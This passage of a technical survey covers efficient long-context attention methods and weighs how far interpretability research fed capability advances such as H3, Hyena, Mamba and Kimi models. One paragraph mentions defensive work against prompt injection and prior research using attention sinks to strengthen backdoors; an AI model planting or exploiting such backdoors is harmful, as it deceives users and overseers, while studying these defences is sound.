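If only a few heads do retrieval, the others do not need the whole KV cache. Guangxuan Xiao, who led the StreamingLLM paper and coauthored the retrieval-head study, then combined both findings in *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024). The method keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and gives every other head only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, as in StreamingLLM.

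They chose the heads differently from Wu and colleagues. Each key-value head receives a gate α between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (first and recent tokens only)

All gates start at 1, and the model's own parameters stay fixed. Training then adjusts the gates to reduce both the difference between this model's final vectors and those of the original and the sum of the gates. A gate stays high only if restricting its head would damage the result. The training texts contain ten random passwords that the model must repeat at the end, because ordinary text has too few tokens that depend on distant context. After 2,000 steps, which take several hours on eight processors, the team keeps the full cache for the heads with the highest gates.

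Llama-2-7B kept nearly all its accuracy with a full cache for 25% of its heads, and Llama-3-8B did so with 50%. Both shares are far above 5%. In Llama-3-8B, attention heads share keys and values in groups of four, so the software has to keep a group's full cache if any of its heads needs it. If 5% of heads needed the full text and were scattered at random, about 19% of groups would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). The rest of the difference presumably comes from the broader criterion, which also includes heads that use distant text without copying it word for word.

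The saving for Llama-3-8B is easy to work out. One token takes up 131,072 bytes in its cache, so a text of 1,048,576 tokens requires:

- with a full cache for every head, 1,048,576 × 131,072 bytes ≈ 137.4 gigabytes
- for the half of the heads that keep everything, 1,048,576 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 68.7 gigabytes
- for the other half, with 64 first and 256 recent tokens, 320 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 0.02 gigabytes

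The cache shrinks to 68.7 gigabytes, almost half. For a text ten times as long, the restricted heads would need the same 0.02 gigabytes, but the other half would need ten times as much as before, so DuoAttention slows the cache's growth without stopping it. Measured total memory fell at most 1.67-fold for Llama-3-8B, because the model's parameters take up the same space as before, and at most 2.55-fold for Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B generated text up to 1.5 times as fast, and Llama-2-7B up to 2.18 times as fast.

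Combined with lower numerical precision, DuoAttention fitted 3.3 million tokens onto one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, 6.4 times as many as the standard setup. The lower precision contributes more than the choice of heads, because it cuts the cache to a quarter of its size while DuoAttention cuts it to half.

With half the cache, Llama-3-8B could still find a hidden sentence in texts of up to about a million tokens. Both models did nearly as well as with full attention on most tasks in LongBench, a collection of questions about long texts. The table shows Llama-3-70B's results on tests of knowledge, coding and conversation. Each compressed version uses half the cache. H2O is an earlier method that discards tokens according to attention patterns.

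| Cache | MMLU (%) | MBPP coding (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.4 | 47.9 | 8.93 |
| DuoAttention | 79.4 | 47.1 | 9.14 |
| H2O | 79.3 | 32.1 | 7.16 |
| StreamingLLM | 77.5 | 5.6 | 5.41 |

StreamingLLM applies the same restriction to every head and loses most of the model's coding ability. Choosing which heads to restrict avoids nearly all of this loss.

### Other uses of the differences between heads

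*RazorAttention* (2024), published a few months before DuoAttention, describes a related method. It also keeps the full cache for retrieval heads, but it condenses the distant tokens of all other heads into one "compensation token" instead of deleting them. Reducing the cache of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 16%, and protecting the same number of random heads brought no benefit. Without the compensation token, the model did noticeably worse on the needle test, even though the retrieval heads kept everything. With it, the method was almost lossless when it dropped 70% of the cache in the other heads. This suggests that the other heads make some use of distant text but need only a coarse summary of it.

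More recent methods draw finer distinctions between heads than a two-way split. *HeadWiseKV* (2026) gives each head its own cache budget in hybrid models. At 128,000 tokens, it scored close to the full cache on retrieval and on remembering conversations, and outperformed it on two sets of tasks in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. The paper tentatively attributes this improvement to the smaller cache containing less distracting material. *Distance-KV* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assigning each head a single role, since a head may be useful for retrieval at some distances and not at others. It estimates each head's usefulness separately for each range of distances.

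Head-level findings have also influenced how researchers build models. *HydraHead* (2026) describes a hybrid that gives some heads full attention and others linear attention within the same layer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) aims to make models better at using long contexts, not just to save memory. It starts from Wu and colleagues' retrieval score and optimises the retrieval heads themselves. If that works well, the study of retrieval heads will have made models more capable as well as more efficient.

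### How much of this is safety research

The work on sinks owes little to safety-motivated interpretability. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues used some of the same techniques, such as plotting attention patterns and replacing tokens to test an explanation, but they wanted to make deployment more efficient. They found the sink because window attention had failed so badly, and anyone who tried to fix it by putting tokens back into the cache could have found the same remedy. They also note that researchers working on low-precision models had observed something similar. Gates were developed independently in recurrent networks, and the Qwen team studied them to improve performance and training stability.

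Retrieval heads are more closely connected to interpretability research. Wu and colleagues name induction heads as an important inspiration, together with CopyNet, an older network that copies words from its input to its output. They reasoned that if special heads account for in-context learning, others might account for retrieval. They present the result as a contribution to mechanistic interpretability and hope that it will help reduce hallucination, improve reasoning and compress the KV cache. Reducing hallucination would make models more reliable, which some people would count as safety, but the other two aims are about capability and cost.

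DuoAttention owes less to interpretability research. It selects heads by measuring how much the output changes when a head loses access to distant tokens, which does not require knowing what the head does. Xiao and colleagues adapted this procedure from a technique for pruning image networks, and in their comparison it chose heads much better than methods that inspect attention patterns. An engineer with no interest in interpretability could have devised it. However, the team trained the gates on password retrieval because they already believed that retrieval distinguished these heads, and training on ordinary text gave considerably worse results. The concept of a retrieval head therefore helped them mainly by suggesting what to optimise for.

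Safety researchers have in turn borrowed from this work. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds trainable gates to attention to protect models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. In an ordinary softmax, lowering the scores of all tokens by the same amount changes nothing, because the weights still add to one. In the gpt-oss models, the same change moves weight from the text to the learned sink, so a gate can make a head attend less to the text as a whole. *Surgery* (2026) uses attention sinks to limit the damage when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful data. But its survey of earlier work also lists research that used sinks to make backdoors (hidden behaviours an attacker plants in a model) more effective.

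## What the papers credit to interpretability, and what existed before

The experiments on H3, Hyena and Mamba compare layers, so they cannot show what the designers would have built if Anthropic's researchers had never published on induction heads. The designers' written accounts of their sources give some indirect evidence, as do the dates of earlier work, which show what ideas were already public.

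### What the designers acknowledge

The designers of an architecture may take a test from interpretability research, an idea for the layer itself, or only a reason to work on the problem. Sometimes they just cite a paper as background. A borrowed design idea would be the strongest sign of a capabilities externality, while a background citation is hardly evidence at all. In all five cases below, the clearest contribution from interpretability research is a test.

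| Work | Debt to interpretability | Main sources of the design |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Tests, motivation and a general remark about design | Linear attention, earlier SSMs, recurrent networks |
| Hyena | Tests and motivation | H3, Gated State Spaces, long convolutions |
| Mamba | A test and the intuition behind it | Earlier SSMs, gates from recurrent networks |
| Based | A test, inherited through *Zoology* | Linear attention, attention over a short window |
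| Mechanistic architecture design | Tests | Existing layers in new combinations |

Fu and colleagues credit Anthropic's work for the tests and motivation behind H3. They chose their two tasks because Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had argued that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. For the layer itself, they write that H3 is "loosely inspired by linear attention", from which they also took the multiplications between signals. They also cite classical recurrent networks as an inspiration and compare H3's multiplications to the gates in LSTMs, a recurrent design from the 1990s.

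The H3 paper's appendix credits interpretability more directly. It cites the 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic first described induction heads, and says that such explorations "have informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages", but doesn't specify which part of the design.

The shift SSM, H3's short-term memory, is the best candidate for a component influenced by interpretability. It replaces the simple function that linear attention applies to the keys, so it didn't come from linear attention. Fu and colleagues introduce it as a way to remember what followed a particular event, the ability that the induction-head task measures. The induction-head circuit therefore probably influenced the task and, through it, the layer, although they cite no interpretability research where they introduce the shift SSM.

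In the April 2023 version of the Hyena paper, Poli and colleagues write that they used tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to identify which properties of attention to keep. They also cite Olsson and colleagues as part of the evidence that attention uses only a small portion of its quadratic capacity on language. This gave them a reason to expect that a layer that needs less compute could match attention.

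The paper's appendix credits the tests more broadly, to interpretability, research on in-context learning, and general language model benchmarks. Of the paper's five example tasks, only associative recall resembles what an induction head does. The others are majority voting, counting, arithmetic, and learning a function from examples.

Poli and colleagues credit other work for the Hyena layer itself. They extended H3's formula from two gates to any number, a step they attribute to butterfly decompositions, which split a large matrix into a product of simpler ones to make multiplying by it faster. The idea of generating a filter with a small neural network came from work on representing images and other signals.

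Mamba drew on interpretability in much the same way as Hyena. Gu and Dao credit the induction-head task with part of their intuition but not with the form of their gate. The Based team took its test from *Zoology*. The 2024 paper on mechanistic architecture design has a more specific link to interpretability, because its compression task comes from an interpretability finding, though one unrelated to induction heads.

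### How safety researchers learned of the case

The 2023 forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a problem that its author had considered mostly theoretical. Some safety researchers already knew about the H3 paper. One commenter recalled that people on Twitter had worried about H3 as a capabilities advance that came from interpretability, and that this worry had helped prompt an earlier post on whether to publish such research.

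The author argued that interpretability work had inspired H3, and that H3 can handle longer context windows than transformers because its computation grows as n log n instead of n², where n is the length of the input. The author thought H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Even so, the author took the risks of publishing more seriously because of the example.

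Both claims are accurate, but they concern different parts of H3. The n log n growth comes from the Fourier-transform convolution, not from interpretability, and earlier SSMs such as S4 already used that convolution.

The post's quotations are also weaker evidence than they appear. For H3, it quotes a sentence from the appendix about a construction "inspired by" Olsson and colleagues, but that sentence describes a different model, a two-layer attention model that can solve associative recall. The post omits the appendix's remark about what informed H3's design, which would have supported the argument better.

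The post quotes the Hyena paper as acknowledging that the work "would not have been possible without" research on the "mechanistic understanding of Transformers". The acknowledgements in the paper's April 2023 version contain no such sentence. They thank colleagues, funders and two companies that provided computing power.

The sentence comes from a blog post announcing Hyena. Poli and colleagues published it on 7 March 2023 on the site of Hazy Research, a Stanford group. They also posted it on the blog of Stefano Ermon's Stanford group, and that copy matches the quotation word for word, including the citation format.

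The ellipsis in the quotation replaces two credits that come before interpretability in the full sentence. They are for earlier work on long-sequence models, including H3 and RWKV, and for new ways of building long convolutions. The interpretability credit covers more than induction heads, since two of the three works cited are about grokking, in which a small network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

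The blog post's less quotable account of how the team worked is better evidence of influence. Poli and colleagues write that their breakthrough came from scaling down the problem to tasks that take at most a few minutes to run. They used these tasks to look for differences in quality between architectures and then to refine Hyena. But they credit H3 with the groundwork for designing models this way, so if interpretability affected Hyena, much of the effect came through H3.

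### What a citation can prove

A citation shows that the designers knew of a work when they wrote their paper, but not that they knew of it when they had the idea. Researchers sometimes build a test and later find a well-known paper that explains why the test matters. They can also pick up an idea from a talk or a colleague and never cite its source, so a missing citation doesn't rule out influence.

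"Would not have been possible without" is a conventional way to thank people, and the Hyena team applied it to three large bodies of research at once, so it would be a mistake to read it as a considered judgment that Hyena could not exist without interpretability. Fu and colleagues' remark about the design of H3 is more informative because designers know directly what they were thinking about, though they may not know what they would have tried otherwise. Dated drafts showing which designs the team considered before and after reading the Anthropic papers would be much stronger evidence than either statement.

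### Associative recall is older than induction heads

For associative recall, Fu and colleagues cite *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, which Ba, Hinton and colleagues published in 2016, a year before the first transformer paper and about five years before Anthropic's researchers described induction heads. Yet Poli and colleagues call both recall and induction "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". A reader who relied on that label would wrongly credit interpretability research with creating the recall test, when it only made the test more prominent.

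The induction-head task takes its name and purpose from Anthropic's work, but it checks a whole model's answer, whereas Olsson and colleagues' test on repeated sequences scored individual heads. Fu and colleagues therefore mainly took from Anthropic an argument about which ability mattered, not a ready-made version of either of their tests.

That argument was valuable because a designer who looked only at Long Range Arena, the usual benchmark for long sequences, would have had little reason to suspect that SSMs were bad at recall. S4 had the best results on that benchmark, but its close relative S4D did badly on the induction-head task.

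On the other hand, everyone could see that SSMs had worse perplexity on text than transformers, so designers had a strong incentive to look for the cause even without a theory of induction heads.

### Mixing in the previous token

In an ordinary transformer, a previous-token head prepares the keys that an induction head matches. By 2021, engineers were instead building this step into the layer by mixing each token's vector with the previous token's.

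RWKV, the recurrent model that the Hyena team later used for comparison, mixes each token's representation with the previous token's in a step called token shift. Primer, a transformer variant from Google researchers, applies short convolutions to the queries, keys and values. Its designers found these convolutions through an automated search for architectures that model language well, which required no knowledge of induction heads.

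Olsson and colleagues made a similar change to the architecture in 2022 to further test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They looked for a change that would make the heads easier to form.

Ordinary one-layer transformers cannot form induction heads, because no earlier head can write the previous token into the keys. The group supplied this information directly with what they called smeared keys:

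k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and k′ⱼ is the key that the head uses instead. Each head learns its own number α, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key because no token comes before it.

The "Mrs Dursley" example shows why this works. Suppose a head learns a σ(α) of 0.1. The key at "D", the first token of "Dursley", is then 10% the key for "D" and 90% the key for "Mrs". Suppose also that the query at the second "Mrs" would score 10 against a pure "Mrs" key and 0 against any other. It scores 9 at "D" but 1 at the first "Mrs", where only 10% of the mixed key comes from "Mrs". After the softmax, "D" receives e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much weight as the first "Mrs". The head can then copy "D" without relying on an earlier layer.

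If, as the group hypothesized, induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer models developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely have. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. The experiment shows that an induction mechanism is enough to produce a large improvement, but large models may also learn from context in other ways. Olsson and colleagues rate the result as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

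Smeared keys are a convolution over the keys that covers two tokens. In its simplest form, H3's shift SSM is also a short convolution over the keys, although it can reach further back. Smeared keys are therefore the most plausible specific design idea that the H3 team could have taken from Anthropic. But Primer already had short convolutions on the keys, so the team could also have found the idea there.

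Hyena goes further in Primer's direction, applying convolutions three tokens wide to all the signals it computes from the input. Poli and colleagues found that long, slowly decaying filters work well with filters that pick out specific inputs, and they note that H3 similarly pairs a diagonal SSM with a shift SSM. They knew H3 well, so they did not discover this independently, but their result suggests that designers could arrive at such a pairing by experiment.

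### The order of events

The table lists when the main ideas behind these architectures appeared.

| Date | Work | Relevant idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | LSTM | Gates that multiply signals |
| 2016 | Ba, Hinton and colleagues | Associative recall, as cited for H3 |
| 2020 | Linear attention | A running total of key-value products |
| 2021 | S4 | An SSM that trains as a long convolution |
| 2021 | RWKV and Primer | Mixing in nearby earlier tokens |
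| 2021 | Elhage and colleagues | Induction heads in toy transformers |
| March 2022 | Olsson and colleagues | Smeared keys, and the case that induction heads drive in-context learning |
| June 2022 | Gated State Spaces | An SSM with a gate, also combined with attention |
| December 2022 | H3 | Two SSMs and two gates, tested on induction and recall |
| March 2023 | Hyena blog post | Any number of gates, with filters from a small network |
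| 2023 | Mamba | A memory whose update depends on the input |

### Would the architectures have appeared anyway?

Interpretability's counterfactual contribution is the part of these advances that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without it. The size of that contribution depends on whether designers could have found the same ideas elsewhere, whether something else could have done the same job, and whether the advance lasted.

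The components of H3 were available outside interpretability research. Linear attention supplied its overall form, earlier SSMs supplied its long-term memory, and recurrent networks had used gates for decades. The technique of mixing in the previous token was public by 2021. Interpretability research contributed the argument that a simple kind of recall underlies much of what transformers learn from context, which designers could not easily have found elsewhere. This argument gave them a reason to choose a test of recall from among many possible tests.

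The publication dates do not show how much that reason mattered. S4 appeared in 2021 and Gated State Spaces in June 2022, while Anthropic's induction-head papers came out in 2021 and March 2022, so there was hardly any period when designers had strong SSMs but could not have read about induction heads. H3 followed less than ten months after the 2022 paper, when SSMs were improving quickly anyway. The dates would suggest a large influence if the field had struggled for years and then solved the problem soon after Anthropic's papers, or no influence if someone had built H3 before them.

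Hyena and Mamba could quite possibly have been developed without tests from interpretability research. The Hyena team chose its filters with associative recall, a test that predates Anthropic's work, and for Mamba, Gu and Dao could have relied on selective copying or on perplexity alone.

H3 is the harder case, because Long Range Arena had not exposed the weakness that H3's designers fixed. A close look at errors on ordinary text could have exposed it. *Zoology* later traced much of the perplexity gap to repeated pairs of tokens, using an analysis that required no artificial task. But its researchers already suspected recall, so their success doesn't show how quickly someone without that suspicion would have found the weakness. For developers willing to keep a few attention layers, the Gated State Spaces hybrid was already almost as good as the H3 hybrid.

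Interpretability seems more likely to have brought H3 forward by months than by years. The components were public and the poor perplexity was obvious, so researchers could have reached a similar layer in several other ways. This is a judgment about plausible alternatives, because no citation or date can directly measure how much later H3 would have appeared without interpretability.

H3 did not last long in its original form. Within about a year, Hyena had replaced its filters and Mamba had replaced its fixed rule for updating memory. The same commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none of those advances had, to the commenter's knowledge, contributed to state-of-the-art models.

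H3 can still matter through its successors. Hyena generalises H3's formula, and Gu and Dao tested selection inside the H3 architecture. Together AI, which worked with the Hazy Research group, built a 7-billion-parameter model called StripedHyena by grafting parts of Hyena and the transformer together. The company reports better quality than transformers at every training budget it examined. Hyena's designers had set out to remove attention completely, but StripedHyena combines their layer, which needs less computation, with some attention.

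The recall tests have outlasted the first layers they helped produce. In 2026, designers were still using multi-query recall to test architectures that share little with H3. If interpretability did speed up this research, it may therefore have done so more by helping designers decide which new layers deserve a full training run than by contributing any one component.

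## Which long-context models in use contain these components

In 2023, a commenter on the forum post about H3 knew of no capability advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. That claim can now be given a better test, because several developers of large open models describe their layers in detail in technical reports from 2025 and 2026. Two of them, Moonshot AI in China and NVIDIA in the United States, have built models in which most of the layers that move information between tokens keep a fixed-size state. Other developers have kept attention in every layer, though some use a more efficient form of it.

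### Kimi Linear

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describe a Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. One in four of its sequence layers uses full attention. The other three use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the strongest of the four kinds of linear attention that Lindqvist and Orvieto tested on recall. KDA updates its state S at each token:

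Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

The matrix Diag(α) decays the old state at a separate rate for each channel. The bracket on the left then removes what the state currently returns for the key k, and the last term stores the new value v in its place. The number β controls how strongly the layer removes the old value and stores the new one.

Suppose the state returns 2 for the key "a", and the pair "a 2" appears again. Plain linear attention adds the second 2 to the first and returns 4. The H3 paper's hand-built solution avoided this problem with a special code. KDA removes the old 2 before it writes the new one, so it still returns 2 if β is 1, the key has length 1, and nothing fades. Under the same conditions, if the second pair is "a 5" instead, KDA returns 5.

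This overwriting is called the delta rule. Zhang and colleagues trace it to older work on neural networks as associative memories, in which each new pair acts as a small training step that corrects what the memory returns. KDA's direct predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, uses the same rule with only one forgetting rate per head. Neither the delta rule nor KDA's finer control over forgetting comes from the study of trained transformers.

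The recall tests do have a link to interpretability. *Kimi Linear* compares KDA with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 on three small tasks, including the multi-query recall test from *Zoology*. The other two are repeating a random sequence backwards and tracking 64 separate stacks of items. In two-layer models, on sequences of 256 to 2,048 tokens, KDA was the most accurate on every task and learned recall and reversal much faster than Gated DeltaNet.

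Moonshot says it uses the recall test because it correlates highly with language modelling performance, and cites *Zoology* for this. *MDN* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of linear attention, gives the same reason and describes KDA as optimised for associative recall. The correlation is less general than either paper implies, but it tends to hold among closely related layers, and KDA is a close relative of Gated DeltaNet. The published results don't show whether the tests guided Moonshot's design or only confirmed it afterwards.

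Moonshot added full attention because it regards retrieval from long texts as the main weakness of pure linear attention. To choose the ratio, the team trained 16-layer models with the same amount of computation:

| KDA layers per attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
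| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The difference between one and three KDA layers is too small to mean much, but three need a smaller cache. Even the model with a single attention layer came within 1% of the attention-only model. But a model can have good perplexity and still have poor recall, so the comparison on long texts is more informative. The next table gives scores at 128,000 tokens for models trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The average includes several tests not shown in the table.

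| Model | RULER | MRCR | LongBench v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 81.3 | 22.6 | 36.1 | 52.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 80.5 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| KDA hybrid, with position encoding in its attention layers | 78.8 | 22.0 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| KDA hybrid, without it (Kimi Linear) | 84.3 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did better than full attention on average only when its attention layers had no position encoding. With position encoding, the same hybrid did slightly worse than full attention. The advantage on long texts therefore doesn't come from KDA's better recall alone. KDA also contributes indirectly, because its layers process tokens in order and so supply the position information that the attention layers lack.

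Kimi Linear uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers, which shrinks the KV cache by up to 75%. Zhang and colleagues report up to six times the generation throughput of full attention at a million tokens. The model processes prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as full attention does, and million-token prompts 2.9 times as fast.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot then used the design in a much larger model, which *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as having 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and a context of one million tokens. The model has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, according to LMSYS's post *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter model used softmax attention in every layer.

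K3's attention layers also save memory in a different way. They use multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. SGLang, the project behind the software, gives the cache sizes per layer and token, from which the contribution of each method follows. For a million tokens:

- 93 layers of ordinary attention with 96 heads, at 48 kilobytes per layer and token, would need about 4,460 gigabytes.
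- 93 layers of latent attention, at 1.125 kilobytes, would need about 105 gigabytes.
- 24 layers of latent attention need about 27 gigabytes, and the KDA layers add 0.05 gigabytes per processor.

Compressing the keys and values reduces the cache about 43-fold, and replacing attention with KDA in most layers reduces it a further fourfold. The compression method, which gives the larger reduction, was not based on research into induction heads or recall tests. The fourfold reduction still matters in practice, because without it the cache for one user's text would take 105 gigabytes, more memory than many processors have.

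K3 also contains two smaller components discussed earlier. One is the short convolution, shown in Moonshot's diagram of the KDA block, which mixes in the previous few tokens much as smeared keys and H3's shift SSM do. Removing these convolutions from the small *Kimi Linear* model raised validation perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70. Mixing in the previous token has lasted best of the design ideas that interpretability may have supplied, although the Primer transformer already had such convolutions in 2021.

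K3's attention layers have the other component, the gate on the attention output that Qiu and colleagues studied, which reduces attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that Moonshot has published benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of how much attention still goes to the first token. It is therefore unclear whether the gate removes the sink at that length, or whether K3 would do worse on long texts without the gate.

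### Mamba layers in Nemotron 3

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models have the most direct link to the architectures of 2022 and 2023. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes them as mostly Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with "a select few" attention layers. The mixture-of-experts layers use only some of their parameters for each token. NVIDIA chose this mix of layers to generate text more efficiently.

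*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the smallest model, with 30 billion parameters, has a context of up to a million tokens and up to 3.3 times the throughput of competing models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports the same context for a model with 120 billion parameters, with up to 2.2 times the throughput of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 7.5 times that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. These ratios don't isolate the effect of Mamba-2. Part of Super's speed may come from predicting several tokens at once and from being trained in a 4-bit number format. NVIDIA has since extended the design to 550 billion parameters in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

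Other developers also build on these models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Super trained further on material that includes Welsh legislation and parliamentary proceedings.

Mamba-2 failed every task in Moonshot's small tests, including recall, yet NVIDIA uses it in most of its model's sequence layers. Tuning may partly explain the failure, since Okpekpe and Orvieto found that the original Mamba learns recall only in a narrow range of learning rates. But a hybrid can also work despite weak recall in most of its layers if a few attention layers handle the lookups, as Fu and colleagues' results with hybrids suggested in 2022. A developer who rejected Mamba-2 for its recall score would have missed a design that works at 550 billion parameters.

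The commenter's claim is therefore less accurate now in one respect. Gu and Dao said that part of the intuition behind Mamba came from the induction-head task, and NVIDIA now uses Mamba's successor at a scale that few had tried in 2023. Moonshot tested KDA on a recall task that became prominent through interpretability research, then used KDA to build one of the largest open models. "State of the art" is still an overstatement, since Moonshot itself ranks K3 behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

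Nemotron 3 and K3 both use input-dependent forgetting, which came from recurrent networks, and K3 adds the delta rule. Neither uses H3's pair of fixed state space models or Hyena's long filters, which were interpretability's most direct contributions. Interpretability still gets credit for tests and motivation, but it is hard to say how much either company needed them.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

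The Chinese company MiniMax reached the opposite conclusion. Its MiniMax-Text-01 mixed linear and full attention, but M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in every layer. M2 has 230 billion parameters and a native context of 192,000 tokens, according to *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* (jianyuh, 2026). Within a week of Moonshot's paper, MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

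The company's small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, such as MMLU and LongBench. But a larger hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts to reach an answer. The team built a proxy measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. The team did not trust the result because nobody knew whether the measure would still predict real performance in an even larger model.

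This is a serious objection to relying on small recall tests. A model that can return the value for a key may still fail to use that value to find the next key. Moonshot's comparison at 128,000 tokens partly supports MiniMax's worry. On Frames, a test whose questions draw on several documents, Kimi Linear scored 58.8 and full attention scored 60.5. However, MiniMax's hybrid used an older kind of linear attention, and MiniMax's post gives no figures for the deficit, so its experience doesn't show that KDA would fail in the same way.

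MiniMax's other reasons concern software. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but existing programs spent so much time moving data that they left much of the processor's speed unused. Linear attention was also more sensitive than full attention to low numerical precision.

Prefix caching was another problem. It lets a service reuse its work when several requests begin with the same text. A KV cache makes this simple, because the entries for the shared beginning stay valid however the text continues. A recurrent layer overwrites its state as it reads, so the state at the end of the shared beginning is lost unless the software has saved a copy. MiniMax expected engineers could solve such problems. By July 2026, Moonshot AI had written a version of prefix caching for KDA, and it reports that over 90% of the input in coding work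 comes from the cache.

MiniMax also tried to save memory by converting a full-attention model to use short windows in some layers or heads, but performance got noticeably worse as texts grew longer. The team's explanation, which draws on interpretability, is that retrieval heads and induction heads form early in training and further training can hardly change them. Developers could look for these heads and exempt them from the windows, as DuoAttention does, but MiniMax considers it nearly impossible to find them all.

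Here a production team used findings about induction heads to explain why a more efficient design had failed. The post includes no experiment that tests this explanation, but the explanation fits Xiaomi's better results with short windows, since Xiaomi trained its test models with the windows from the start instead of adding them later.

MiniMax wrote that it was still working on efficient attention and expected linear and sparse attention to become more useful as texts grew longer. Some readers still took the post as proof that efficient attention had failed. tscholak, whose team was developing hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had never claimed this. In 2026, VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention.

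### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V4

Sparse attention keeps information about the whole text in memory but reads only a small part of it for each new token. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) argues against hybrids because a fixed-size state blurs distant information and a short window discards it, which is a reason a developer might prefer sparse attention. The paper promotes a competing method, and its objection is weaker against hybrids that keep full attention in a quarter of their layers. Still, the objection explains why some developers would rather compress the cache than replace it.

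*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with a context of one million tokens. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, and almost all of its layers alternate between two kinds of compressed attention. The first uses learned weights to merge the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, then selects which merged entries to read. The second merges the entries of every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries. Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

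To make the selection, a small set of index heads gives each merged entry s a score for the current token t:

Iₜ,ₛ = Σₕ wₜ,ₕ · ReLU(qₜ,ₕ · Kₛ)

Each index head h compares its query with the entry's key. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the weights w determine how much each head counts. The model then runs attention only on the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. At a million tokens, that is about 0.4% of the 250,000 merged entries. The index still scores all of them, so the work per token grows with the length of the text, but the scoring uses small vectors and 4-bit numbers.

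DeepSeek estimates that the cache at a million tokens is about 2% of the size it would be in a common layout with eight key-value heads of 128 dimensions, which is also the layout of Llama 3 8B. A rough calculation comes close:

- A layer in the common layout stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 4,096 bytes per token.
- An entry in DeepSeek-V4 has 512 numbers that serve as both key and value. It stores 64 of them in 2 bytes and 448 in 1 byte, for 576 bytes in total.
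- Half the layers store one entry per 4 tokens and half store one per 128, an average of 0.129 entries per token. That makes 74 bytes, or 1.8% of 4,096.

The index keys account for most of the rest. Merging tokens reduces the cache nearly eightfold, sharing one vector between all heads reduces it fourfold, and lower precision nearly halves it. The new cache is a tenth the size of the one in V3.2, DeepSeek's previous model, which already used sparse attention.

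None of these savings depends on a finding from interpretability, but the design includes a learned attention sink, which DeepSeek credits to OpenAI and to Xiao and colleagues. gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash also use the sink, making it one of the most widely adopted ideas from the study of trained transformers. DeepSeek's description of the architecture includes no comparison with a version lacking the sink, so the sink's contribution to V4 is unknown.

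### What else lengthened context

Much of the growth in context length came from techniques that work in ordinary transformers. FlashAttention reduced the memory needed to train on long texts, and sharing keys and values between attention heads shrank the cache that stores them. DeepSeek-V4 shares a single set across all heads.

Context parallelism splits a text across several processors so that it can be longer than one processor could hold. The processors exchange keys and values in an attention layer, while in a recurrent layer each one has to account for the state left by the preceding part of the text. DeepSeek had to adapt the method to its merged entries, and *FlashQLA* (2026) adapts it to Gated DeltaNet.

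Developers also have to prepare a model for token positions beyond those it was trained on. The A.X K2 model handles 128,000 tokens natively and 256,000 when YaRN rescales its position encoding, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi Linear has no position encoding in its attention layers, so it needs no rescaling.

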